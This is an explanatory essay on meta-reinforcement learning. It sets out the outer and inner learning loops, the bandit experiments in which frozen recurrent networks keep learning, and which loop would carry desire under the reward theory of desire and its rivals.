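# Meta-reinforcement learning and desire: does the slow outer loop or the fast inner loop carry it?

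## How one agent can contain two reward-learning processes

Meta-reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns, from reward, how to learn from reward. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes it as using one learning method that needs a lot of experience to produce another that needs little. Its example is a robot cook. Kitchens have different layouts, and a robot that learned each customer's kitchen from scratch would take too long and might do damage. Its makers could instead train it in many practice kitchens, until it needed only a short search of an unfamiliar one to find the pots and start work. Beck and colleagues call this an aspiration. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, a neuroscience paper, traces the underlying idea to the psychologist Harry Harlow, who observed "learning to learn"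 in 1949.

A meta-reinforcement learning system contains two processes that learn from reward, a slow outer loop and the fast inner loop it produces. This matters to philosophers who explain desire through reward learning. Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly, for example, defend the reward theory of desire, on which to desire something is to constitute it as a reward, in a sense tied to such learning. Anyone who applies the theory to a meta-learning system has to decide which process it concerns.

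### Reward, value and the prediction error

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. The learner, called an agent, may be a program, a robot or an animal, and it acts in an environment. At each step the agent is in some state, meaning its current situation. It takes an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a number called the reward. The rule that assigns this number is the reward function. In machine learning a designer writes this rule, which might give 1 when a pull of a slot machine pays out and 0 when it does not.

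The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over a whole run of steps, or episode. Researchers call the total the return. They usually discount it, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t times its size, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps ahead adds 0.81 to the return. A policy sets the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows its policy.

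Reward and value often differ. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, gives the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high value because it leads to drinking the coffee.

An agent rarely starts with correct values, so it keeps estimates and corrects them as it goes. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives a simple rule for this. After each step the agent computes

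δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the state it has just left, r the reward it received and s′ the state it has reached. The quantity δ (delta) is the reward prediction error: what the agent obtained, plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. The agent then adds a fraction of δ, the learning rate, to its estimate for s.

Suppose a state has an estimated value of 0.2. The agent acts, receives a reward of 1, and the episode ends. Because no state follows, V(s′) is 0 and the error is δ = 1 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28. If the same thing happens again, the error shrinks to 0.72 and the estimate rises to 0.352. If the second attempt instead earns no reward, the error is −0.28 and the estimate falls to 0.252. When the reward equals the estimate, the error is zero and the estimate stays the same.

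The term γV(s′) lets value spread to states where the agent never receives a reward. Suppose an earlier state has an estimate of 0.1, and the agent moves from it, without reward, into the state now worth 0.28. With γ = 0.9 the error is 0.252 − 0.1 = 0.152, so the earlier state's estimate rises a little too. Sutton and Barto compare this to a driver who expected to be home in thirty minutes but is still stuck in traffic after twenty-five. The driver can revise the estimate on the spot, before getting home.

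Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes actor-critic methods, which learn a policy, called the actor, as well as a critic that estimates values. When an action turns out better than the critic estimated, the algorithm makes that action more probable in that state, and when it turns out worse, less probable.

### Weights, activations and memory

In a small problem, the agent can keep its estimates in a table with one entry per state. For larger problems, programmers use a neural network, a large set of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a stored strength, called its weight. Each unit has a momentary level of activity, called its activation, which depends on the weights and the network's current input. Ordinary training makes lasting changes to the weights, while activations change with every new input.

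Many networks compute each output from the present input alone. As long as the weights stay fixed, such a network responds to the same input in the same way, whatever happened a moment before. In a recurrent network, by contrast, part of the activity at one step becomes part of the input at the next. The recurrent networks that matter for meta-reinforcement learning follow the rule

h_t = f_θ(h_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1})

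Here h_t is the hidden state, a list of activation levels at step t. The observation at that step is o_t, and a_{t−1} and r_{t−1} are the previous step's action and reward. The symbol θ (theta) stands for all the weights, and f_θ for the calculation the network performs with them. The probabilities of the next action depend on h_t. Since each hidden state depends on the one before it, h_t can retain some information from every step since the start of the run. Murphy describes it as an implicit summary of past observations.

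A network can therefore use its activity to do what the value update does by overwriting a stored number. For example, a single hand-built unit could have an activity at each step equal to 0.9 times its previous activity plus 0.1 times the last reward. If the activity is 0.2 and a reward of 1 comes in, the activity rises to 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.28. If the next pull gives no reward, it drops to 0.252. These are the same figures as before, but this time the weights, 0.9 and 0.1, have not changed. The unit holds what it has learned only in its current activity, so resetting that activity to zero would erase it.

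### The outer loop and the inner loop

Nobody has to build such a unit by hand, because meta-reinforcement learning trains a recurrent network on many related tasks, and a learning procedure of some kind forms inside it. One example of such a task is the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, which has two levers that each pay out with their own probability. A computer draws new probabilities for every task. A network that always pulled the left lever would do well in about half the tasks and badly in the others, so there is no fixed answer worth storing in the weights. Trying both levers and then staying with the one that pays better would help in every task.

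Two groups published this design at almost the same time, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*. Beck and colleagues set out the training step by step. The program draws a task and puts the hidden state at its starting value. The network then works on the task for many steps. At each one it receives the current state, its last action and its last reward, and its hidden state changes accordingly. After a batch of tasks, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses the rewards from all of them to adjust θ, and the program draws new tasks. The adjustments aim to raise

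J(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_t ]

which is the discounted reward summed over the whole stay with a task and then averaged (that is what E stands for) over the distribution of tasks and the chance events within each. The sum includes the early steps, when the hidden state holds little information about the levers, as well as the late ones. Weights that lead the network to the better lever sooner earn a higher total, and so training moves θ towards them.

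The outer loop slowly adjusts θ over many tasks. The inner loop works quickly within a single task, as changes in h_t change the network's behaviour. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of a neighbouring field, describes the pair as a two-level optimisation in which the outer loop learns a learning algorithm and the inner loop is that algorithm, which in turn learns a policy. According to Duan and colleagues, the weights encode the fast algorithm, and the activations hold its current state on the task. The inner loop can therefore keep learning after the weights are frozen. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) states this explicitly, and Wang and colleagues tested it on bandits. The 2019 paper adds that the inner algorithm may have very different properties from the one that trained it.

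The loops also differ in how long their results last. When a new task begins, the program resets the hidden state, and the information about the old levers disappears with it. Changes to the weights remain. (The word "episode" can mislead here. Wang and colleagues use it for one whole stay with one task. Duan and colleagues allow several episodes per task, let the hidden state run on from one to the next, and reset it only when the task changes.)

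Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) apply the same division to brains in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They suggest that people learn about specific examples over short periods and acquire the abstract skills behind them over longer ones. Changing the weights would correspond to lasting change in the connections between neurons, and the hidden state would correspond to the ongoing activity of neurons that feed back on one another.

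In some other methods, the inner loop also changes the weights. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced one such method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). The agent adapts to a new task by making one or a few small weight adjustments, and the outer loop tunes the starting weights so that those adjustments help as much as possible. Freezing the weights would stop both loops, so the contrast between learning in weights and learning in activity applies only to memory-based methods.

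### Two routes for one reward

Suppose that during training the network pulls a lever and the lever gives a reward of 1. The outer loop includes this reward in the sum it uses to compute changes to the network's weights. The network also receives the reward at the next step as the input r_{t−1}, alongside the observation. Wang and colleagues describe these two uses of the reward as parallel.

Standard reinforcement learning needs only the training route. The algorithm uses reward to improve the policy, but the policy itself takes only states as input. Beck and colleagues explain why meta-reinforcement learning also needs the other route, in which the policy receives reward as an input. Tasks may have different reward functions, and the network does not know at the outset which one applies, so the inner loop needs some information about reward to work out a good policy.

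An experimenter can disable either route and leave the other working. Setting the outer loop's learning rate to zero stops rewards from changing the weights, but they still reach the hidden state. If the experimenter instead removes the reward input, the outer loop still adjusts the weights, but the network no longer has evidence about which lever gives rewards. When Wang and colleagues tried this, performance on their bandit tasks fell to chance. The two routes could also use different reward values, since nothing in the design requires them to be the same.

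Programmers write a prediction-error formula into the outer loop's training code, but nobody writes one into the inner loop. Training determines how the hidden state uses r_{t−1}, and the resulting procedure need not resemble the outer rule. Wang and colleagues stress that it can have its own effective learning rate and its own way of exploring. One has to examine the network to find out whether it computes anything like δ.

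The networks that Wang and colleagues trained compute both the value estimate V and the action probabilities from the hidden state h_t. V can therefore change within a task while every weight stays fixed. A run of payouts changes h_t, and V may rise as a result, even though the training rule that would normally compare V with the actual reward is switched off.

### Which loop the question of desire concerns

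Researchers in the field have a general thesis about goals, which Murphy reports under the name of the reward hypothesis: all that people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising expected total reward. Murphy adds that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Even someone who accepts the hypothesis has more to settle in the case of a meta-trained network, because the outer loop adjusts weights to raise reward across tasks, and the inner loop adjusts behaviour in response to reward within one. Few authors have asked directly which of these, if either, would give a system desires. There are four possible answers:

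- The outer loop carries desire, so that what a system desires depends on what drives the changes in its weights, and its quick adjustments within a task are only a means of satisfying those desires.
- The inner loop carries desire, so that a network can desire things while its weights stay fixed, and its training is the history that gave it the capacity.
- Both loops carry desire, in which case one system has two sets of desires, which may agree or conflict.
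- Neither loop carries desire, either because both lack something that desire requires or because desire does not consist in reward learning at all.

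## What makes a state a desire on the reward theory and its rivals

Choosing among these four answers requires a view of what a desire is. A desire usually has several effects at once. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, or feel the urge to if she can't yet. She is pleased by the thought of tea and not by her lack of it, and her mind keeps returning to it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects are part of what a desire is and which merely tend to accompany it. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, reports three main answers: desires essentially lead to action, involve pleasure, or open us to learning from reward.

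Schroeder defends the answer about learning, which bears most directly on a system with two learning processes. The case for it begins with an objection to the answer about action, which most philosophers accept.

### Radioman and the action-based theory

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version of the action-based theory. On this version, to desire P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs were true. The reference to beliefs matters because a theory based only on tendencies would imply that a woman with a stutter desires to stutter.

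Adding beliefs does not remove every such case. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault. The belief may lead him to serve that way, perhaps by making him nervous. He is then disposed to do what he believes will make him double fault, though he does not want to double fault.

In the best-known case of this sort, Warren Quinn's Radioman turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from doing it and can give no reason for wanting the radios on. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, uses the case to motivate the search for another theory, because Radioman has the disposition to act but does not seem to have the desire. The case will not persuade someone who thinks he does want the radios on in some thin sense.

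The action-based theory also seems to leave out some desires. A person can want a committee to decide in her favour whatever she does, or want never to have been born, and no action will help with either. Defenders may call these attitudes wishes, or insist that they still involve a disposition to act, though reasonable people rarely act on it. Some philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, define a desire as a state whose function is to produce action. That version handles the tennis player, since causing double faults is not the function of his belief.

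### The reward theory

Schroeder set out his alternative in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). The faces are action, pleasure and reward, and he holds that only reward is essential to desire. He and Arpaly developed the theory in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their definition, quoted by Pober, to have an intrinsic desire regarding P is "to constitute P as a reward".

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. Suppose a drunken reveller is making noise outside and a woman in bed wants not to yell at him. If she only wants to avoid having rocks thrown at her window, her desire is instrumental, because keeping quiet is a means to that. If she wants to be a tolerant person, keeping quiet is an instance of tolerance, and Arpaly and Schroeder call her desire a realizer desire. They think instrumental and realizer desires come from a person's intrinsic desires and beliefs, so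 the theory is about intrinsic desires.

Here, "reward" is a technical term for whatever triggers reinforcement learning. A reward need not be a prize or be earned. Arpaly and Schroeder say we have this sort of learning in mind when we remark that someone "learned to speak more in class".

Their main example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer with a more experienced partner. Juan sees his partner approach and takes a matching step back. The partner smiles and the dance continues smoothly. Suppose Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, making him more likely to step back at the right moment next time. Then the smile, or something it signifies, is a reward for him, and according to the theory he desires it. Plausibly he has an intrinsic desire for his partner's approval and a realizer desire for the smile. If no learning signal had followed, the smile would not have been a reward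 for him, even if he had enjoyed it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reward theory holds that to desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning. Juan's brain must therefore represent the smile, or whatever the smile stands for, before it can count as a reward. If a drug altered his habits without his representing anything, it would not be something he desired on this definition. The theory treats aversions the same way, with a punishment system in place of the reward system.

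### Why a standing desire is not a burst of signal

Juan's learning signal lasts only a moment, but his desire for approval persists even when he is asleep or thinking about something else. Philosophers call such a desire standing. An occurrent desire is active now, like the one that gets a person up to fetch a slice of cake.

Schroeder identifies a desire with the way the reward system is organised, rather than with a burst of learning signal, because people have standing desires that persist between such bursts. To desire something is to be organised so that representations of it, if they occur, will contribute to reward signals. Pober compares the desire to a light bulb, which is there whether or not it is lit. Flicking the switch corresponds to representing the rewarding thing, and the light coming on corresponds to the learning signal. Pober adds that the desire consists in how the parts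 of the system connect, and that it may be the basis of a disposition but is not itself one.

The representation need only *contribute* to a signal, and the formula for the prediction error shows why this matters. Suppose that a smile from his partner is worth 1 to Juan, that he fully expects one, and that he expects nothing further afterwards. When the smile comes, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and he learns nothing from it. He presumably still wants his partner to smile, though, because the smile still adds 1 to the calculation, and without it the error would have been −1. So a desire can survive when there is nothing left to learn, as long as the representation still contributes to the signal.

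On this theory, the strength of a desire can also be measured by the amount of learning that its apparent satisfaction would cause. This has an advantage over measuring strength by action. A man may be readier to help a child when he is in a good mood and wide awake than when he is low or sleepy, but few people would say that he wants the child to do well any less when he is sleepy. A learning-based theory can hold the strength of his desire constant while its effect on his behaviour varies.

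### Desire as a natural kind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that learning-based theories of desire have the least initial credibility of those it surveys. Nobody acquires the concept of desire by hearing about reinforcement learning. These theories also imply that a creature that by its nature could neither move nor feel might still have desires, if it could represent things and learn in the right way. It could want sunny days without enjoying them, minding cloudy ones, or having any urge to change the weather.

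Schroeder and Arpaly are willing to accept this because of their method, which Pober calls natural kindism and traces to Paul Griffiths's work on emotion in the 1990s. The method starts with the stereotype of a mental state, meaning what the state typically does. Desire's typical role is above all to motivate intentional action. The next step is to use psychology and neuroscience to find what in the brain plays this role. If one scientifically useful kind of thing does, then desires are states of that thing, and research will determine their other properties. If two quite different things share the role, the word does not name a single kind. The usual example is "jade", which names two different minerals. Griffiths drew this conclusion about emotion.

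The familiar effects of desire thus help researchers find it but need not define it. Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* presents intrinsic desires as brain states that commonly, but only contingently, cause impulses to act. It locates these states in the brain's reward system, which works by releasing dopamine.

Carolyn Morillo accepts Schroeder's method and examined the same reward system, but she concluded that its activity *is* pleasure, so that desires are episodes of pleasure. Schroeder replies that pleasure is an effect of that activity. Some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system, and rats that have lost the system still seem to enjoy tastes. This is fairly good evidence against Morillo's identification, but it does not show that learning is the essence of desire rather than another of its effects.

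In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan offers further cases meant to close that gap. In a study by Lamb and colleagues (1991), heroin addicts in hospital pressed a lever three thousand times within forty-five minutes for 3.75 milligrams of morphine, a dose that gave them no pleasure and that they rated as worthless. They would not do the same for saline. Tan concludes that something can be a reward without giving pleasure. Tan also argues that a reward need not strengthen behaviour, using the example of Galen Strawson's imaginary Weather Watchers, who cannot move but feel hope on sunny days and despair on cloudy ones. Sunshine seems to be a reward for them, although they have no behaviour for it to strengthen.

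These cases support each other less than Tan suggests. We are persuaded that the morphine was a reward by people's behaviour, specifically how hard they worked for it, whereas the Weather Watchers case persuades us because of how they feel. Neither case includes a measured learning signal, and someone who held that a reward must produce either pleasure or a change in behaviour could accept both.

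A review of *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions the book's use of the word "reward". In ordinary speech, a reward is something deserved or something a person consciously works towards, while in experimental psychology it is whatever reinforces behaviour. As the reviewer reconstructs the argument, getting a reward in the ordinary sense consists in getting something one desires, and reinforcement learning theory explains the nature of reward, so it also explains the nature of desire. This conclusion follows only if "reward" means the same thing throughout. *What desires are, and are not* (2017) goes further and argues that learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for desire. It proposes a cluster of criteria that together suffice for a paradigm case of desire, though none is necessary or sufficient alone.

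Whether the reward theory can apply to a machine depends on how one defines the reward system. Pober defines it by its inputs, its outputs and the calculation that connects them, and treats the dopamine circuit as the mechanism that fills this role in mammals. Tan also allows that other mechanisms could fill it. Tan argues that an actor-critic learner constitutes things as rewards and so can plausibly have desires. This argument requires the learner to represent things, and here Tan relies on teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents by its function. But an ordinary actor-critic learner has only one learning process, so Tan's conclusion does not settle which loop of a meta-trained network would have the desires.

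### Pober's revision: expected and received reward

Pober accepts the method and agrees that desires are states of the reward system, but thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong states. The prediction error compares received reward, r, with expected reward, which the values V express. Arpaly and Schroeder associate desire with received reward. On Pober's Revised Reward Theory, to desire P is to expect, through the reward system's predictions, that P will be rewarding.

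Suppose Marge has never eaten frog legs and feels disgusted at the idea, but she tries them out of politeness and loves them. Homer remembers adoring Milky Way bars as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. The original theory seems to imply that Marge had wanted frog legs all along, because they produced a positive learning signal in her, and that Homer had not really wanted the chocolate, because it produced a negative one. Most people would say instead that Marge formed a new desire at dinner and that Homer very much wanted his Milky Way.

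A defender of the original theory could reply that perhaps Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and did not know that frog legs do, while Homer wanted a certain taste and falsely believed that the bar would supply it. Pober grants that this story works, but objects that it leaves out the desires we would naturally ascribe to Marge and Homer. He does not rest his theory on this objection.

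His main argument concerns timing, and he introduces it with an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues (1992). They gave monkeys two levers. When a light blinked, pressing the left lever, but not the right, brought apple juice. Early on, the monkeys pressed both levers somewhat erratically, and their reward system produced its signal when the juice came. Later they pressed only the left lever, and the signal came when the light blinked and no longer when the juice came.

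The prediction error accounts for the shift. Suppose that the juice is worth 1, that γ is 1, and that the monkey expects nothing before the light. When the light comes on, no juice has arrived, but the state is now worth 1, so δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The light is now a cue for juice. In Pober's terms, the monkey's desire for juice is its reward system's standing readiness to produce a learning signal in response to such cues. This requires an existing link between cue and juice. Marge's system had no cues for the pleasures of frog legs, so she did not desire them beforehand.

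The argument is that a desire's most typical effect is to get someone to act, and the action has to come before the person has the thing desired. Received reward can change only when the thing arrives or afterwards, while expected reward can change as soon as the person sees it coming. So the occurrent desire, the state that moves someone to act, must be activity on the expected-reward side. Since an occurrent desire is an activated standing desire, the standing desire must be a state of the expected-reward side too.

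The timing point looks right to the extent that prediction errors explain motivation. The premise open to challenge is that an occurrent desire is just the standing desire activated. A defender of Arpaly and Schroeder could say that Juan's standing desire for approval has trained his predictions over the years, and that these predictions now move him. His desire would then explain his action without being its immediate cause. Since Arpaly and Schroeder already hold that desires cause action only contingently, this reply would require little change to their theory.

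Arpaly and Schroeder considered placing desire on the expected side but rejected the idea for a different reason, which is that a prediction can be true or false and a desire cannot. Pober answers with Bence Nanay's distinction between what a representation is about and what its owner should do with it. Someone may both believe and want that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. The belief and the desire have the same content, which will turn out true or false. If the morning is grey, the person should give up the belief but need not give up the desire, which would give them a reason to turn on a weather machine if they owned one. On this view, a desire can share its content with a prediction as long as it plays a different role in the person's life.

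The choice between the two theories affects how we judge addicts. Pober reads research by Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson as showing that addictive drugs lead the reward system to overestimate how rewarding the drugs will be, though Pober notes that Berridge and Robinson interpret their results differently. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that part of what drives an addict is an excess of expectation, not desire, and that this reduces the addict's blame. If expectations of this kind are desires, as Pober thinks, the excess is more desire and the argument fails.

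### Drives, pleasures and other rivals

Hunger is an awkward case for the reward theory. Schroeder treats even desires for food as merely instrumental, as the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out. Because these desires rise and fall with appetite, he thinks they serve an unconscious intrinsic desire to keep blood sugar and the like near set levels. The reviewer finds it a stretch to say that a hungry child reaching for a roll wants only this for its own sake.

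Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, argues that desires and basic drives, such as the drive for food, are separate kinds of state, and he counts it as an advantage over Schroeder's theory that his account keeps them apart. One of his reasons comes from experiments on incentive learning, in which an animal has to find out what something is now worth to it. For example, Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson (1991) found that making an animal ill after it had eaten a food did not change how it worked for that food until it came into contact with the food again. The animal had acquired an aversion before the value that guided its work changed. If desires are learned values of this kind, as Butlin's contrast suggests, then an internal signal of need is not yet a desire, and neither is a reward signal that has not yet changed a learned value.

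Pleasure-based theories hold that desire is essentially a matter of feeling. On a simple version, to desire P is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that P, and displeasure in its seeming that not-P. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, offers the counterexample of Charlotte, who longs to watch an odd sport again but would lose interest as soon as she learned that she would, or would not, get the chance. He therefore revises the theory so that to desire P is to be disposed to feel pleasure in what one imagines when one imagines P. The revised theory counts Charlotte as having the desire. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, instead distinguishes desires that involve feeling from goals, and thinks many philosophers confuse the two. If desire requires pleasure, neither loop of a network would carry desire unless the network could feel something, and nothing in the training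 procedure turns the reward, which is a number, into a feeling.

On holistic theories, no single feature defines desire, and a creature has a desire when it shows enough of the usual features together, such as acting to get something, enjoying it and attending to it. Since these theories set no fixed threshold, whether a machine has a desire is likely to be a matter of degree.

### Four questions to ask about a learning loop

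These theories were mostly built for people and animals, but Butlin's forthcoming handbook chapter *Desire in AI* considers the case for and against attributing desires to various AI systems. Butlin suggests in the abstract on PhilPeople that such systems may help us evaluate proposed conditions for desire. For a network with two loops, the theories differ on four questions. The answers sketched here come from applying the theories, not from their proponents.

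- Does representing an outcome drive learning in the loop? The reward theory requires this. The outer loop's weight update would go through even if the network represented nothing about how the reward came about. The inner loop does take the last reward as an input, but someone still has to show that the resulting change in activity is learning of the relevant kind.
- Does the state persist? A standing desire has to outlast any momentary activity. This appears to favour the outer loop, because the weights outlast a reset. But the arrangement by which a payout changes the hidden state is itself stored in the weights. The network's readiness to learn from payouts therefore survives a reset too, and that is the part of the system that resembles Pober's light bulb.
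- Does it move the agent to act? The action-based theory makes this the whole matter, and Pober's timing argument depends on it. A weight update can influence only later tasks, whereas a change in the hidden state can influence the very next pull.
- Does it concern received or expected reward? The reward input belongs on the received side and the value estimate V on the expected side. But in Wang and colleagues' networks V only shares a source with the action probabilities, so a change in V need not be what alters the choice. Anyone applying Pober's theory would have to find a prediction in the network that does move it.

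The first question applies only to theories that tie desire to learning. On the action-based theory, a trained policy could have desires while neither loop was learning anything. It would need only something like beliefs and a disposition to act in ways that would bring about some outcome if those beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach a similar conclusion about language agents, which combine a language model with other parts so that it can interact with an environment. They find that almost all the theories they examine allow such agents to have beliefs and desires.

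Theories that look to a system's history fall in between. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Butlin argues that reinforcement learning is the kind of process that produces goals, and that supervised learning, in which a system learns to reproduce correct answers, is not. Applied to a meta-trained network, this view would let the network keep its goals after training stopped, but those goals would come from the outer loop.

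## A recurrent network that keeps learning after its weights are frozen

Wang and colleagues' network kept improving in bandit experiments while its weights stayed fixed, so these experiments are the simplest case for asking whether a network could have desires after training.

### What the frozen network does

In Wang and colleagues' first experiment, each of two levers had its own probability of giving a reward of 1, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and fixed for an episode of 100 pulls. The network's memory consisted of 48 LSTM units, a common type of recurrent unit with gates that control how much it keeps from one step to the next. Before each pull, the network received its last action, its last reward and the number of the pull. After 20,000 training episodes, they set the learning rate to zero and ran 300 new episodes, resetting the hidden state at the start of each.

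They scored the network by its cumulative regret, which adds up what it lost by pulling the worse lever:

R_T = Σ_t (μ* − μ_{a_t})

Here μ* is the average payout of the better lever and μ_{a_t} is that of the lever pulled at step t. If the levers pay with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, each pull of the worse one adds 0.5 to the regret. A network that pulled at random would have a regret of about 25 after 100 pulls. If the network learns within the episode, its regret rises at first and then levels off.

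Wang and colleagues compared the network with three methods that people had designed for bandits. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each lever's average payout, with larger bonuses for levers pulled less often, and picks the lever with the highest total. Thompson sampling makes a random guess at each lever's payout rate, based on the evidence so far, and pulls the lever with the highest guess. The Gittins method computes one number for each lever from its record, allowing for what future pulls might reveal. Choosing the lever with the highest number is the best possible strategy when the levers are independent and the pulls continue forever, with later payouts discounted.

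The frozen network had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling but higher than the Gittins method. Wang and colleagues trained 100 versions with different settings and plotted the average of the best five. They picked the five using half of the test episodes and reported results on the other half, which guards against lucky scores, but a typical version may still have done worse.

Duan and colleagues tried larger problems, with up to 50 levers and 500 pulls. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 problems for three of their nine set-ups.

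| Set-up | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins (approximate) | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 levers, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 levers, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 levers, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network matched or slightly beat the designed methods on short problems. Duan and colleagues point out that most of those methods aim for good results in the very long run, which leaves some room to beat them over a few pulls. On the longest problem, the network fell well short of the Gittins method. To find out why, they trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins method's choices, and it did as well as the method itself. The network could therefore represent a good enough procedure, but the slow reinforcement learning algorithm had failed to find it.

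Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick repeated the bandit demonstration in their 2018 paper on the prefrontal cortex. With payout probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, the frozen network tried both levers and soon settled on the better one. With 0.6 and 0.4 it took longer to settle.

### Four pulls by hand

A small example shows how choices can change while the rule that produces them stays the same. Suppose an ideal chooser has four pulls and starts with no idea how often either lever pays, so that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Probability theory then gives the estimate

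(wins + 1) / (pulls + 2)

for each lever. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, use the same formula to predict tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Before any pull, each lever's estimate is 1/2.

| Pull | Result | Left estimate afterwards | Right estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left pays | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Left pays nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
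| 3 | Right pays | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The chooser starts with the left lever, wins, and pulls it again. That pull loses, so with two pulls left, both levers have an estimated 1/2 chance of winning. The right lever is the better choice because it is still untried, so one result would change its estimate more. If the chooser pulls right and wins, that lever's estimate rises to 2/3 and the chooser stays with it. If it loses, the chooser goes back to the left lever, at 1/2. The expected total is 1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/2), or about 1.083 wins. Pulling left again has an expected total of 1.05, because a win would raise that lever's estimate only to 3/5. So the chooser switches to the right lever, and when that pull wins, it stays there for the last one.

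The formula and the method for comparing levers stayed the same, and only the record of wins and pulls changed. In the network, the weights take the place of the formula and the hidden state that of the record. No one gave the network this formula, and it may only approximate it. Resetting the hidden state corresponds to wiping the record, which returns both estimates to 1/2.

Training can also build in a different starting assumption. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on two levers whose payout probabilities always summed to 1, so a good left lever meant a bad right one. In their "medium" problems, one lever paid with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25. If the left lever pays on the first pull, the chance that it is the better one rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Its estimated payout rises to 0.625, and the right lever's falls to 0.375 even though the network hasn't pulled it. A second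 win on the left raises the chance that it is better to 0.9. In the "easy" problems, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, one win is enough to reach 0.9.

Networks trained on correlated levers did about as well on them as the Gittins method, and better than networks trained on independent levers. In the 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues also found that a network with experience of correlated levers identified the better one sooner. In the 2016 experiments, training on correlated levers made networks worse at independent ones, presumably because they relied on a connection that no longer held. But networks trained on easy or medium problems also did well when the probabilities could take any value, as long as they still summed to 1.

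### Is this reward learning?

According to the reward theory, a payout is a reward for the network only if representing it drives reward-based learning. Wang and colleagues (2018) call the procedure in the network's activity a "full-fledged" reinforcement learning procedure. It handles the choice between trying levers and exploiting the best one, maintains a representation of value, and gradually adjusts the policy. They were not discussing desire, but a reward theorist would look for much the same features.

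Two further experiments from 2016 support their description. In one, the network faced eleven levers and had five pulls. Nine levers paid 1 and one target lever paid 5. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and its payout identified the target, with 0.2 meaning the second lever, 0.3 the third, and so on. On the first pull, a random pick from the first ten levers would pay 1.4 on average, and the eleventh only 0.55. The trained network still pulled the eleventh lever first, then pulled the target every time. UCB and Thompson sampling could not use the clue. The network explored by giving up some immediate reward for information, without any change in its weights.

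In the other experiment, the payout probabilities changed during the episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The network had to infer from its rewards which kind of episode it was in. When Wang and colleagues fitted a standard learning rule to its choices, the effective learning rate was higher in the episodes where the probabilities changed quickly. The network also had lower regret than the same rule with the best fixed learning rate. The outer loop was off, so only the network's activity could have adjusted its learning rate.

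Resetting the hidden state between episodes erases the information the network has gathered about the levers. By contrast, Juan, the dancer in Arpaly and Schroeder's example, will presumably still step back at the right moment next week. If reward learning must leave a lasting change, then what happens within an episode is not reward learning, and the inner loop does not meet the theory's condition.

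A defender of the inner loop can reply that the levers disappear too, and that an old preference for the left lever would be useless or harmful with the next episode's levers. Since the reset comes only when the task changes, the activity lasts as long as the situation it concerns. The reset also has a purpose in training. Ortega and colleagues list a fixed starting state among the conditions under which training produces a learner that uses its experience correctly.

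They also argue that similar learning can arise without an imposed reset. If an agent with a limited number of memory states receives endless observations, it must return to at least one of those states again and again, and each return can serve as the start of a new episode. We should expect any finite memory to forget in this way, and it is hard to see why a program's deliberate reset should make such a difference to whether the agent was learning.

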